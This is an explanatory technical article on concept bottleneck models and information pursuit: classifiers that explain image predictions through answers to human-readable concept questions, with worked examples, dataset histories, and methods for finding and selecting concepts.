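# Concept-query explanations: classifiers that explain a prediction by their answers to questions about concepts

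## What a concept-query explanation is

A concept-query explanation explains a classifier's prediction by listing questions about the input and the classifier's answers to them. A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as a species to a photograph, a severity grade to an X-ray, or a topic to a headline. Most accurate classifiers are neural networks trained to predict the label directly from the input. Researchers call such a network a black-box model because people can't interpret its intermediate calculations. A concept-query classifier instead first answers questions such as "Is the belly yellow?" or "Is there a bone spur?" and then predicts the label from the answers alone, so the answers serve as the explanation.

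Each question, called a query, asks about a concept, meaning a property that a person can name and check, such as "striped chest". The answer is usually a number called the concept score, often the probability that the concept is present. A classifier's question set is all the queries it may use.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the design as f(g(x)). The concept predictor g turns the input x into k concept scores, and the label predictor f turns those scores into the final prediction. For a knee X-ray and ten questions, g reduces the image to ten numbers, and f receives only those numbers. A classifier with this restriction is a concept bottleneck model (CBM), and it computes the answers to all its questions at once. The other well-known design, information pursuit, takes the questions one at a time and stops when the label is nearly certain.

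In both designs, the explanation covers only the second step. *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey by Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), calls this selective interpretability: a person can follow how concepts lead to a label, but the network that turns pixels into concept scores remains as complex as any other. For example, if the concept predictor predicts a yellow belly, the explanation doesn't show why.

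### All the answers, with their weights

The simplest label predictor has a fixed weight for each concept, multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the products. Suppose, to invent a small example, that a classifier decides from three questions whether a photograph shows a certain species of bird:

score = −1 + 2 × (yellow belly) + 1.5 × (hooked bill) − 2 × (black throat)

A yellow belly and a hooked bill count in favour of the species, and a black throat counts against it. For one photograph, the concept scores are 0.9 for the yellow belly, 0.1 for the hooked bill and 0.8 for the black throat.

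| Concept | Concept score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow belly | 0.9 | 2 | 1.80 |
| Hooked bill | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Black throat | 0.8 | −2 | −1.60 |
| Constant | | | −1.00 |
| Total | | | −0.65 |

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), converts the total into a probability, here about 0.34, so the classifier rejects the species. The table is the explanation, and it shows that the throat counted most against the species. Suppose a birdwatcher looks at the photograph and sees that the throat is only in shadow. Setting "black throat" to 0 removes its contribution of −1.60, which raises the total to 0.95 and the probability to about 0.72, so the classifier accepts the species. Replacing a concept score and recomputing the prediction is called an intervention.

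An intervention changes a number inside the model, so its effect shows only how the model behaves. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. A model can still use swelling to predict the arthritis grade, and correcting a wrong swelling score can improve the prediction, but reducing the patient's swelling would not change the arthritis.

In the invented example, the contributions and the constant add up exactly to the score. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, call this property attribution completeness. It depends on the label predictor being a weighted sum. Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer for birds, but for knees they used a small three-layer network, in which no concept has a fixed weight. Someone using the knee model can see the ten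 answers and change them to see how the grade changes, but cannot read the rule that connects them. Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable by Design*, object that a CBM's step from concepts to label is still a black box, and that making it linear assumes a simple relation that often does not hold.

### A chain of questions and answers

Their alternative is the query-answer chain, the sequence of questions and answers that led to a prediction. One example uses a photograph of a Great Crested Flycatcher. The first five answers described a bird with a perching-like shape, an all-purpose beak and a yellow belly, but no yellow throat or yellow upperparts, which left only four of 200 species likely. The sixth answer, about a black breast, ruled out the Green Jay and Scott's Oriole. The seventh, about the colour of the back, separated the flycatcher, whose back is buff, from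 the Tropical Kingbird, whose back is greyish. After nine questions the classifier gave the flycatcher a probability of 99%. Chains for the bird photographs averaged 14.7 questions, out of 312 available. The first question is the same for every photograph, but each later one depends on the answers so far, so two birds can receive quite different explanations.

Choosing the next question requires a measure of how uncertain the label still is. The usual measure is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits, where p is the probability of each possible label and the sum runs over all of them. Suppose, for simplicity, that the four species left after the fifth question are equally likely. Each contributes ¼ × 2 = ½ bit, so the entropy is 2 bits, which is also the number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to identify one of the four.

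Information gain is the expected fall in entropy from learning the answer to a question. Four equally likely species have an entropy of 2 bits. If two of them have a black breast, asking about it leaves two equally likely species whatever the answer, which is 1 bit of entropy, so the question gains 1 bit. If only one species has a feature, asking about it identifies the species one time in four, but three times in four it leaves three candidates and 1.58 bits, so the expected gain is about 0.81 bits. Asking about a feature that all four species share gains nothing. Information pursuit picks the question with the largest gain at each step.

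A question set is sufficient if its answers predict the label as well as the whole input does. If the set omits something the label depends on, no choice of questions from it can make up for the omission. Chattopadhyay and colleagues require that any two inputs with the same answers to every question also have the same label probabilities. A set can fall short of this, as their experiment on news headlines shows. It used 1,000 questions, each about whether a certain word occurs, so the answers did not capture word order. "Dog bites man" and "Man bites dog" would receive identical answers, and no classifier could tell them apart from those answers alone. Knab and colleagues point out that CBMs rely on sufficiency as an unstated assumption. Where the assumption fails, a classifier either loses accuracy or has scores that carry information beyond the concepts they are named after.

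### Explanations added after training

Unlike concept-query explanations, most explanations of neural networks are post-hoc, meaning that they analyse a black-box model after it has been trained. They are appealing because explaining the model this way leaves it unchanged, so it does not reduce its accuracy, and nobody has to supply concepts during training.

The most familiar post-hoc explanation of an image classifier is the heatmap, or saliency map, which colours each pixel by its estimated importance for the prediction. If a heatmap highlights a bird's throat, the viewer still does not know whether the throat's colour, shape or texture mattered. Heatmaps also may not describe the model at all. Chattopadhyay and colleagues cite Adebayo and colleagues, who found that several popular methods behaved much like edge detectors and barely responded to changes in the model's parameters.

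Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared information pursuit with two heatmap methods on small black-and-white images, using 3 × 3 pixel patches as the queries. They let information pursuit choose patches until it stopped, took the same number of patches from each heatmap method, and measured how well each selection predicted the label. On handwritten digits, the patches from information pursuit gave 96.8% accuracy, against 88.0% for the better heatmap method. On handwritten Japanese characters, the figures were 91.0% and 88.9%. On pictures of clothing, the better heatmap method was more accurate, with 88.4% against 85.6%. The test somewhat favours information pursuit, because the same kind of statistical model both guided its choices and scored the patches. It also measures how informative the patches are, not how faithful a heatmap is to its network.

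Probes come closer to concept queries. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a finished network's internal activations to test whether they contain information about a concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that probing research flourished between 2016 and 2019 and found many kinds of information in networks, from syntactic categories to sentence length. But a network may contain information about a concept without using it. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) points out that researchers train the probe separately from the network, so it may pick up a correlation that plays no part in the network's prediction.

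Koh and colleagues compared linear probes with bottleneck models. Probes on a standard bird classifier got 9% of the concept answers wrong, against 3% for the bottleneck models. On knee X-rays, the typical error (the root mean square error) was 0.68 for the best probe and 0.53 for the bottleneck models. The bottleneck models had seen concept labels throughout training and the standard networks had not, so the gap mostly reflects the value of teaching the concepts from the start. The more basic difference is that changing a probe's answer does not change the network's prediction, even if the probe is perfect. Nobody knows how to alter the activations so that only that one concept changes. The same holds for a network that outputs concepts and a label side by side, because it does not compute the label from its concept answers, however accurate they are.

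Some post-hoc methods also rebuild the network's activations out of concepts that they discover. Kůr and colleagues show that the contributions then describe the rebuilt network, so their sum can differ from the original prediction by up to the error between the original and rebuilt networks plus the error between the rebuilt network and the contributions. A bottleneck that predicts with a weighted sum has neither error, because its contributions add up exactly to the prediction.

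### Why a user might want one

Koh and colleagues begin with a radiologist using a model to help grade a knee. She may want to know whether the model detected a narrow joint space. If it detected a bone spur that she recognises as an image artefact, she may want to remove the spur from the model's findings and see the new grade. Inspecting and correcting concepts this way is most useful when they are easier to judge than the label. For example, many people who couldn't name a bird's species can tell the colour of its wing.

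Developers can also use the answers to diagnose errors. In an example from Knab and colleagues, a model mistakes a living room for a bedroom, and the concept scores show whether it wrongly detected a bed or drew the wrong conclusion from a correct list of objects, which would need a different repair. The answers also help with accountability. Chattopadhyay and colleagues note that medical regulators have stressed the need for diagnostic algorithms to explain their decisions, and a stored list of answers gives a reviewer specific statements to check against the X-ray. These uses depend on the answers being right. Koh and colleagues say that when concept accuracy is low, interventions cannot be expected to give meaningful results.

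### Early history

The question-by-question form is the older of the two. Geman and Jedynak introduced it in 1996, in *An Active Testing Model for Tracking Roads in Satellite Images*, and modelled it on the game Twenty Questions. Their "questions" were filters that respond to short stretches of road, and a program chose them one at a time to remove as much uncertainty as possible about where the road ran. Given a starting point and a direction, the program followed highways in southern France for about a hundred kilometres. Geman and Jedynak aimed for speed and accuracy, and their filters were not concepts in the sense used here.

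Attribute classifiers introduced readable concepts in 2009. Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, trained 65 classifiers for describable traits such as "bald", "smiling" or "rosy cheeks". A final classifier compared the trait scores of two photographs to decide whether they showed the same person. This cut the error rate on a standard test by about 24% from the previous best. Because many cues to identity are hard to describe, they added a second set of classifiers for likeness to the features of particular reference people. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, used 85 attributes of 50 kinds of animal to recognise kinds for which the system had only a description and no training images.

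Branson and colleagues combined the two lines of work in *Visual Recognition with Humans in the Loop* (2010). In their bird identifier, the user answered questions about a bird's attributes, as in a game of twenty questions, and computer vision reduced the number of questions needed. Neural networks trained straight from pixels to labels soon became more accurate than the attribute systems, and many researchers concluded that using readable concepts meant losing accuracy. But in 2020, Koh and colleagues put the concepts inside a modern network and reported accuracy competitive with black-box models. The survey by Knab and colleagues covers two papers on concept bottleneck models (CBMs) from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

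### The two datasets used most

Much of the evidence comes from two collections of images. Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with about 60 photographs for most species. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, took the photographs from Flickr and the attributes from an online tool for identifying birds. Crowdworkers answered 28 questions about each photograph, and the answer options make up 312 yes-or-no attributes, including 15 for belly colour. Koh and colleagues reduced these to 112. They took a majority vote within each species, because the individual answers were noisy, and kept the attributes that were then present in at least ten species. Most later work uses these class-level labels, which give every photograph of a species the same answers, even if the belly is out of view.

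Caltech also warns that some CUB photographs appear in ImageNet, the large image collection on which developers commonly pretrain networks. Koh and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so their bird classifiers may have been trained on some of the test photographs.

The second collection comes from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a long-term study of knee osteoarthritis with 4,796 participants aged 45 to 79 at recruitment, according to NYU's *Osteoarthritis Initiative* catalogue entry. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 data points from 4,172 participants, where each data point is one knee at one visit. The label is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard measure of severity, which they reduced to four levels. The concepts are ten findings graded by radiologists: joint space narrowing, and bone spurs and hardened bone on both the thigh bone and the shin bone, each recorded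 for the inner and outer sides of the knee. They dropped eight rarer findings, such as cysts, because too few X-rays showed them.

Each X-ray in OAI has its own labels, so two knees with the same grade can have different findings. OAI is also a favourable case because radiologists use these findings to assign the grade. Both collections also came with the questions already chosen and answered, which is true for few other tasks.

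## Where candidate questions come from

Unless a dataset comes with its own questions, as CUB and OAI did, the builder of a concept-query classifier has to find candidates. These can come from professional criteria, crowdworkers, a language model, or the features that a trained network already computes. Knab and colleagues distinguish top-down work, in which the builder writes a concept and then trains a model to detect it, from bottom-up work, in which the builder finds a recurring pattern in the data and then names it.

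### Professional criteria

Some professions already have criteria for the label, as radiologists do for knee osteoarthritis. Questions based on these criteria use the vocabulary of the people who will read the explanation. Engineers Ireland gives "clustered brown dots" and "variegated pigmentation" as concepts a clinician might suggest for recognising melanoma.

Such questions are easy to write, but answering them for the training data takes a lot of work. The knee data that Koh and colleagues used, for example, contain more than 360,000 expert answers.

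The criteria may also be too few or too coarse. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026, *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*) point out that concepts fixed in advance may not predict the label well, and that a model may be unable to learn them from the available data. An accurate network may rely on distinctions that experts have never described. The paper cites the chess engine AlphaZero, from which researchers extracted concepts that they then taught to grandmasters.

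Even a well-founded question is of little use if the reader can't answer it. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) found that concept explanations helped people only under certain conditions, including that the concepts were easy to identify. A "striped chest" on a sparrow is easier to identify than an "operational tone" in an email. The researchers also renamed some concepts in their datasets because the original names might have confused participants.

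### Crowdworkers comparing two examples

Many tasks have no professional criteria, and asking people directly for useful features works badly. In *Flock*, Cheng and Bernstein (2015) asked crowdworkers how to recognise a joke with popular appeal and got answers such as "it makes me laugh".

Comparisons worked better. Each worker saw two unlabeled examples, one from each class, guessed which was which, and then explained in free text how they differed. In early trials the workers could see the labels, but they reasoned more deeply about the differences when they had to guess.

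For each task, three workers wrote explanations for each of 100 pairs, producing about 300 explanations for roughly $20. A program split these into single suggestions and grouped them by wording into 50 clusters. Other workers turned each cluster into a yes-or-no question and voted on the best version, for about $15 more. In a task that used videos of people telling truths and lies about themselves, several remarks about shifty eyes became "Is this person shifting their eyes a lot?" Workers then answered the questions for every example, at about $12 per question.

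Cheng and Bernstein tried this on six two-class tasks, training a classifier on the answers to ten questions. The classifier was more accurate than the crowd's direct guesses on five tasks and equally accurate on the sixth. It distinguished Monet's paintings from Sisley's with 74% accuracy, compared with 64% for direct guesses. On the lie videos, the classifier was 61% accurate and direct guesses were 53% accurate, where chance is 50%.

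The crowd workers noticed useful differences but judged their importance badly. Ten workers ranked the questions for each task by importance, and their rankings were almost unrelated to how strongly the answers correlated with the label. Repetition was the strongest sign of a popular joke, yet workers on average ranked it last. A builder should therefore collect suggestions from people but have the classifier learn the weights.

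However, crowdworkers can't suggest what they don't notice. On fake hotel reviews, a classifier using the crowd's questions reached 72% accuracy, while a simple model using pairs of adjacent words reached 87%. Clustering also tends to lose rare suggestions, which may be the informative ones. One remedy is to ask the crowd again, showing them only the examples the classifier handles badly. For Wikipedia articles with no obvious structural faults, this produced questions about content, such as the level of detail.

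### Asking a language model

A language model can suggest features for a thousand classes without anyone looking at an image. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 three prompts for each class. One asked for the things most commonly seen around it, and another for the broader categories it belongs to. The third read:

> List the most important features for recognizing something as a {class}:

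The prompt included two worked examples, a goldfish and a beer glass, to show the form of the answer. For "scuba diver", GPT-3 listed a wet suit, flippers, a diving tank, and a person wearing a scuba mask and breathing apparatus.

Running each prompt twice takes only six calls per class. Later papers use much the same method with different models. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the same three prompts with GPT-3.5, and *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) uses two of them with GPT-4. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies a similar procedure with GPT-4o to a chest X-ray dataset that had no concepts. A builder who already has a few good questions can put them in the prompt. For film reviews, *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) gave ChatGPT four human-written concepts, including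 acting and cinematography, and asked for more.

The raw lists have several kinds of faults. Most of the examples below come from the 177 concepts that Oikarinen and colleagues generated for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten everyday classes. The last row comes from De Santis and colleagues, who used the method on skin lesions.

| Fault | Examples |
|---|---|
| Names the class | "a cat", "a deer", "cars" |
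| Repeats another concept | "the ocean" and "the sea"; "4 wheels" and "four wheels" |
| Does not occur in the images | "a bed" |
| Cannot be seen | "warm to the touch" |

These faults can't be detected from accuracy. The CIFAR-10 classifier was 86.6% accurate with the unfiltered list and 86.3% with the filtered one. But without filtering, its three largest weights for "automobile" belonged to "cars", "car" and "a car", so the explanation only restated the prediction.

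Chance also affects which concepts are listed. When Oikarinen and colleagues generated a second set of concepts for ImageNet, the new classifier was almost as accurate as the old one (71.89% against 71.95%), but the two could explain the same prediction with quite different concepts and weights. The researchers warn that a language model may miss an important concept, and suggest using it with a human expert.

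The method also depends on the class appearing in the language model's training text, as the CUB birds did for GPT-3. ConceptNet, a graph of everyday concepts that earlier work had used for the same purpose, had nothing for names like "Groove-billed Ani". The bird classifier built with ConceptNet's concepts was 2.2% accurate, compared with 74.3% for the one built with GPT-3's.

Language models also do poorly on rarer species. *Evolving Interpretable Visual Classifiers with Large Language Models* (Chiquier, Mall and Vondrick, 2024) tested five families of plants, fish and lichens, each with five or six species. Features that GPT-3 wrote from the species names gave between 16% and 28% accuracy, little better than guessing.

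Their alternative does not use the names. It starts from random attributes and measures how well they separate the training images, using CLIP, a vision-language model that scores how well a text matches an image. A language model takes earlier lists of attributes, ranked by performance, and writes a new one, which the program keeps if it does better. This raised accuracy to between 42% and 58%. The search had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from training images and GPT-3's features did not. An attribute can also do well in the search without being true of the species, as long as its CLIP scores separate them, so someone who knows the species still has to check the result.

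### Taking concepts from a trained network

A builder can try to derive questions from a network that already classifies well, because the network must compute something that separates the classes. Single neurons are rarely suitable. *ESSI* (2026) notes that a few respond to one recognisable pattern, but most respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that networks represent more features than they have neurons, by spreading each feature over many neurons.

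A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that separates these features. In the version that De Santis and colleagues used, it works as follows:

1. Run the training images through the finished network and record its activations, the numbers that its neurons output. For the bird network, each photograph gives a list **a** of 512 numbers.
2. Compute a strength for every feature, **h** = ReLU(W_Eᵀ(**a** − **b**_D) + **b**_E). The weights W_E and the offsets **b**_D and **b**_E are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature can be fully off.
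3. Rebuild the activations from the strengths, **â** = W_Dᵀ**h** + **b**_D. Each feature adds its own fixed pattern of activations, in proportion to its strength.
4. Adjust the weights and offsets to make ‖**a** − **â**‖² + λΣh as small as possible. The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, and λ sets its size.

The penalty separates the features. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but represents three features. "Yellow" has the pattern (1, 0), "hooked bill" has (0, 1) and "striped" has (0.7, 0.7). An image produces the activations (2.1, 2.1). A strength of 2.1 for both "yellow" and "hooked bill" rebuilds these activations exactly, and so does a strength of 3 for "striped" alone. The total strength is 4.2 in the first case and 3 in the second, so the penalty favours "striped" alone.

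On the bird photographs, fewer than eight of the autoencoder's 512 features were active in an average image. On ImageNet, about 39 of 8,192 were active. De Santis and colleagues then discarded features that were almost never active, after checking that removing them barely worsened the network's predictions.

### Naming the extracted features

The autoencoder is trained without words, so its features have no names. To name them, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained their autoencoder on CLIP, which represents images and texts as vectors in the same space. They compared each feature's pattern with the vectors of 20,000 common English words and named the feature after the closest word. They then used the named features directly as the bottleneck, and one set of them worked for four different classification tasks.

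The names can only be as good as the word list. When Rao and colleagues removed "bridge" from the list, two features for kinds of bridge were named "prague" and "lisbon", after cities with well-known bridges. When they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge", the features were given those more exact names. They also asked people whether the images that activated a feature most strongly had something in common, and whether the name described it. Features whose patterns were far from every word did poorly, so a large distance to the nearest word can indicate a bad name.

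Byrman et al. (2025), in *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*, repeated the work and found that many of the active features did not match their names. They proposed a better way to align the two, which made the concepts more interpretable in a user study but slightly lowered the classifier's accuracy. De Santis and colleagues, who propose a rival method, report a severe mismatch in a discover-then-name classifier. Given a photograph of a Great Grey Shrike, it predicted a flycatcher, and its top five concepts included "kramer", "field" and "flea".

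Their own method replaces the word list with GPT-4.1, a language model that can read images. For each feature, GPT-4.1 receives ten images that activate it strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that do not activate it. Half of the second group are as similar as possible to the first, to make the description more exact. GPT-4.1 then describes what the feature responds to, with instructions not to use a class name. For the shrike, the resulting classifier's main evidence was "black mask across eyes" and "gray body with white underparts".

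De Santis and colleagues treat each name as a hypothesis about the feature, so they don't use the feature itself as the concept score. They have GPT-4.1 label up to about 1,000 images for whether the named concept is present, then train a new concept predictor on those labels. Naming costs $0.02 per concept and labelling $0.14, for a total of about $44 for the 278 bird concepts, $12 for 73 skin-lesion concepts and $424 for 2,648 ImageNet concepts.

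The quality of the names and labels strongly affects accuracy. Replacing GPT-4.1 with an open-source model produced vaguer names, many of them near-duplicates. Only 1,768 ImageNet concepts remained after merging, and accuracy with short explanations fell from 72.2% to 56.8%. GPT-4.1 also mistakenly named some features of harmless moles after skin tone, probably because the highlighting had changed how the surrounding skin looked.

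### Readable questions or the network's own features

The main argument for extraction is that it finds concepts that the network can detect and that predict the label. De Santis and colleagues compared methods, restricting them so that about five concepts, on average, accounted for 95% of the contributions to a class's score.

| Accuracy with about five concepts | Birds (CUB) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
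| Black-box model | 76.7% | 76.2% |
| De Santis and colleagues | 73.7% | 72.2% |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | 58.1% | 62.2% |
| Rao and colleagues (better of two versions) | 48.1% | 60.2% |

The extracted concepts were also easier to learn. Given one bird photograph with a concept and one without it, the concept predictor scored the first higher 90% of the time, compared with 62% for a competing method that used concepts written by a language model (chance is 50%). But GPT-4.1 labelled the images for one method and an object detector labelled them for the other, so some of the gap may come from better labels.

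De Santis and colleagues report that their classifiers still perform worse than black-box models, and that a version with random words as concepts is still far more accurate than chance, which means the scores carry information that the concept names don't describe. The autoencoder needed different settings for each dataset and a person to inspect its features. They also say that all CBMs lack a systematic way to confirm that a concept predictor has learned the concept as intended.

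A more basic objection to extraction is that even the best available name for a feature can be wrong for many images, because one feature may partly match several concepts and one concept several features. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that the best feature for a concept may have a different concept as its own best match.

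Relabelling the images addresses this by making the concept score follow the name. It also weakens the original argument for extraction, because a misnamed feature now yields a readable question about something the network may never have used. User-chosen questions avoid this misnaming because the words come first. A person can read them, but the concept predictor may still answer them from the wrong evidence. According to Knab and colleagues, the top-down order suits tasks where experts or language models can already identify the concepts that matter, and the bottom-up order suits tasks where they can't.

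### Choosing a source for a domain

1. In medicine and other fields with established criteria, start with the criteria. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend this over their own automated method for small specialist datasets that already have concept labels.
2. For behaviour, style or taste, ask crowdworkers to compare pairs. This suits tasks with few classes. Cheng and Bernstein's system handles two, whereas 200 bird species would form 19,900 pairs of classes.
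3. For everyday objects, scenes and well-documented species, ask a language model, and have someone who knows the subject delete bad questions and add missing ones.
4. For rare or poorly described classes, or where known criteria leave a large gap in accuracy, extract concepts from an accurate network. Before accepting a name, show people the feature's strongest images and ask whether they share one property and whether the name describes it.
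5. In every domain, try the questions on a few intended users with real inputs, and rewrite or drop those that they cannot answer.

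## Selecting questions and testing whether they are enough

A language model can write far more candidate questions than anyone will read. In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) collected 500 sentences from GPT-3 for every class, or 100,000 for the 200 bird species in CUB. The builder has to reduce this pool to a small set of readable, distinct questions whose answers still determine the label. These aims conflict, because deleting a question can remove information the label depends on.

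### When a question set is sufficient

Write q₁(x), …, q_K(x) for the answers to K questions about the input x, and y for the label. The set is sufficient if, for every input,

p(y | x) = p(y | q₁(x), …, q_K(x))

Real question sets rarely meet this condition exactly. Kolek, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit*, use a version with a tolerance ε:

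E[ D_KL( p(y | x) ‖ p(y | answers) ) ] ≤ ε

D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero only if they are the same. Its average here equals H(y | answers) − H(y | x), the uncertainty about y given the answers minus the uncertainty about y given the input. This average therefore does not penalize the questions when a photograph is too blurred for any classifier to label.

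An invented example shows how a set can fall short:

| Species | Yellow belly | Hooked bill | Black throat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| D | no | no | yes |

The answers identify C and D but cannot separate A from B. If the four species are equally common, no label predictor can exceed 75% accuracy from these answers, which leave 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average. If a black-box model reaches 98% on the same photographs, the photographs must show a difference between A and B that none of the questions covers. To exceed 75%, the set of questions must include one with different answers for A and B, perhaps about the colour of the back.

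### A practical test

With real data, a builder can run the same check in four steps:

1. Record a yes or no answer to every question for every image.
2. Train a flexible model, such as a small neural network, on the answers alone. A weighted sum might miss combinations of answers that matter.
3. Train a black-box model on the images and compare the two on new images.
4. If the black-box model is clearly better, list the pairs of classes that only the answer-based model confuses, and look for a visible difference between them.

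The answers should be yes or no because an unrounded score can carry extra information. The accuracy of Kolek and colleagues' bird classifier rose from 74.5% to 81.7% when it used unrounded scores with the same number of questions.

A gap can also come from wrong answers. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on crowdworkers' yes-or-no answers about all 312 CUB attributes, and it was only 47.4% accurate. Yang and colleagues' linear classifier on CLIP's image features reached 75.5%. Part of this gap may be due to missing questions, but the crowdworkers' answers were also noisy. Class-level labels, which give every photograph of a species the same answers, hide this problem. As long as no two species have the same answers, the recorded answers predict the species perfectly, whatever the photographs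 show.

Reliable answers from an expert for a few images help to distinguish the two causes. If the expert's answers don't separate two classes, a question is missing, and if they do, the concept predictor is making errors. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second problem. With expert answers for as little as 1% of the images, its method predicts concepts more accurately than classifiers that rely on a vision-language model alone. The method takes the list of concepts as given, so it cannot add a missing question.

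An easier test compares a subset with the full list. *ReCBM* (2026) favours concepts that matter for the label and that the other concepts cannot predict. It then searches for a compact subset that preserves the full model's accuracy on both labels and concepts. Any relevant information missing from the full list is also missing from the subset.

### Choosing concepts from a long list

Yang and colleagues split GPT-3's sentences into short concepts, deleted the class names, and selected a fixed number of concepts for each class, usually 50. For class y, with candidates S_y, they look for the subset C_y that maximises

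F(C_y) = α Σ_{c ∈ C_y} D(c) + β Σ_{s ∈ S_y} max_{c ∈ C_y} φ(s, c)

D(c) is the concept's discriminability. To calculate it, they average CLIP's similarity between the concept and the images of each class, scale these averages to add up to 1, and take the negative of their entropy. A concept that matches only four classes, all equally, scores −2 bits, and one that matches only one class scores 0. The other sum measures coverage. φ is the similarity between two concepts' texts, so each candidate adds its similarity to the nearest chosen concept. The constants α and β set the balance between the two sums.

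The selection is greedy, so it repeatedly adds the concept that gives the highest F. Suppose the candidates for "badger" are "striped fur", "striped coat" and "short legs", with discriminabilities of −1.0, −1.1 and −1.5. The two stripe concepts have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.2 to "short legs", and α and β are both 1.

- "Striped fur" comes first, with F = −1.0 + (1 + 0.9 + 0.2) = 1.1.
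- Adding "striped coat" would then change F by −1.1 + 0.1 = −1.0, because "striped fur" already covers it.
- Adding "short legs" changes F by −1.5 + 0.8 = −0.7, so it comes second, although it is less discriminating.

Both changes are negative, but the number of concepts is fixed, so it matters only which is larger. F is submodular, meaning that a concept never adds more to a set than to any of its subsets. If a submodular function is also monotone, meaning that adding a concept never lowers it, greedy selection comes within a constant factor of the best result without trying every subset. Yang and colleagues describe F as monotone, but discriminability is never positive, so adding a concept can lower F, as it does here. The guarantee therefore does not apply directly.

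Across 11 datasets, the classifier averaged 85.7% accuracy with all the training data, compared with 87.4% for a linear classifier on CLIP's image features. With one training image per class, it averaged 63.4%, compared with 51.7% for the linear classifier. Selecting concepts helped mainly when data were scarce. Compared with drawing concepts at random from GPT-3's candidates, selection raised accuracy by 3.8 percentage points with one image per class and by 0.7 with all the data.

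Selection also made the concepts harder to recognise. Annotators checked the ten images that CLIP matched most closely to each concept, and judged that the concept described 14.1% of the images for selected concepts and 22.5% for randomly drawn ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that CLIP has more trouble matching the selected concepts correctly because they are more specific. Some also can't be judged from a photograph. One of the three most heavily weighted concepts for the Barberton daisy was "named after the city of barberton". The score is higher for texts whose CLIP similarity differs between classes, even if they describe something that isn't visible.

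### Why random words can do as well

Fifty concepts per class adds up to 10,000 concepts for the bird dataset. Yan and colleagues tested whether the meaning of such concepts matters by replacing GPT-3's bird attributes with strings of one to five random English words and training a linear classifier on CLIP's scores. The classifier was as accurate with 512 random strings as with 512 GPT-3 attributes. It lost little accuracy with 256 strings, but its accuracy dropped sharply with 64.

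The reason is that each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in CLIP's image embedding, the vector that represents the image. Enough different sums allow the label predictor to recover the embedding. Suppose the embedding has two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and two meaningless phrases produce the scores

s₁ = z₁ + 2z₂ and s₂ = 3z₁ − z₂

If a species depends only on z₁, the label predictor can calculate z₁ as (s₁ + 2s₂)/7. The prediction is then exactly as good as one made from the embedding, and the phrases contribute nothing to it.

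Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove a general version for scores with random weights. For any linear classifier with weights w on an embedding of d numbers, k random scores can reproduce its output with an expected squared error of at most

λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² for k < d, and zero for k ≥ d

where λ_max is the largest variance of the embedding in any direction. Yan and colleagues' embedding has 512 numbers, so 512 random scores can lose nothing. With 64, the bound is still 87.5% of its maximum. Their phrases do not have truly random weights, but they conjecture that the text embeddings are nearly at right angles to one another, which would have much the same effect.

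Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, got over 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes using random strings such as "hboxpfschan" as concepts, and again using terms from Roman law. They point out that a linear concept predictor followed by a linear label predictor amounts to a single linear classifier on the embedding. To fix this, they add a non-linear step to the concept predictor. They also propose checking the concept list before training by converting each image's concept scores into probabilities and calculating the entropy, which is low if a few concepts stand out. This check can expose an irrelevant list, but it does not show whether a relevant list is complete.

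The result also weakens any selection rule that only preserves the embedding. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) adds the concepts that best reconstruct the image embeddings and stops when every remaining concept is a linear combination of those already chosen. Random words could satisfy this rule too, so the meaning has to come from an earlier step, in which a language model rates the candidates. Anyone who runs the sufficiency test should also repeat it with random words. Rounding the concept scores to yes or no reduces the problem, but enough arbitrary yes-or-no splits can also tell classes apart.

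### Comparing models at a small number of concepts

Srivastava and colleagues reply that models should be compared while each class can use only a few concepts. They define the number of effective concepts (NEC) as the average number of non-zero weights per class:

NEC = (1/C) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[Wᵢⱼ ≠ 0]

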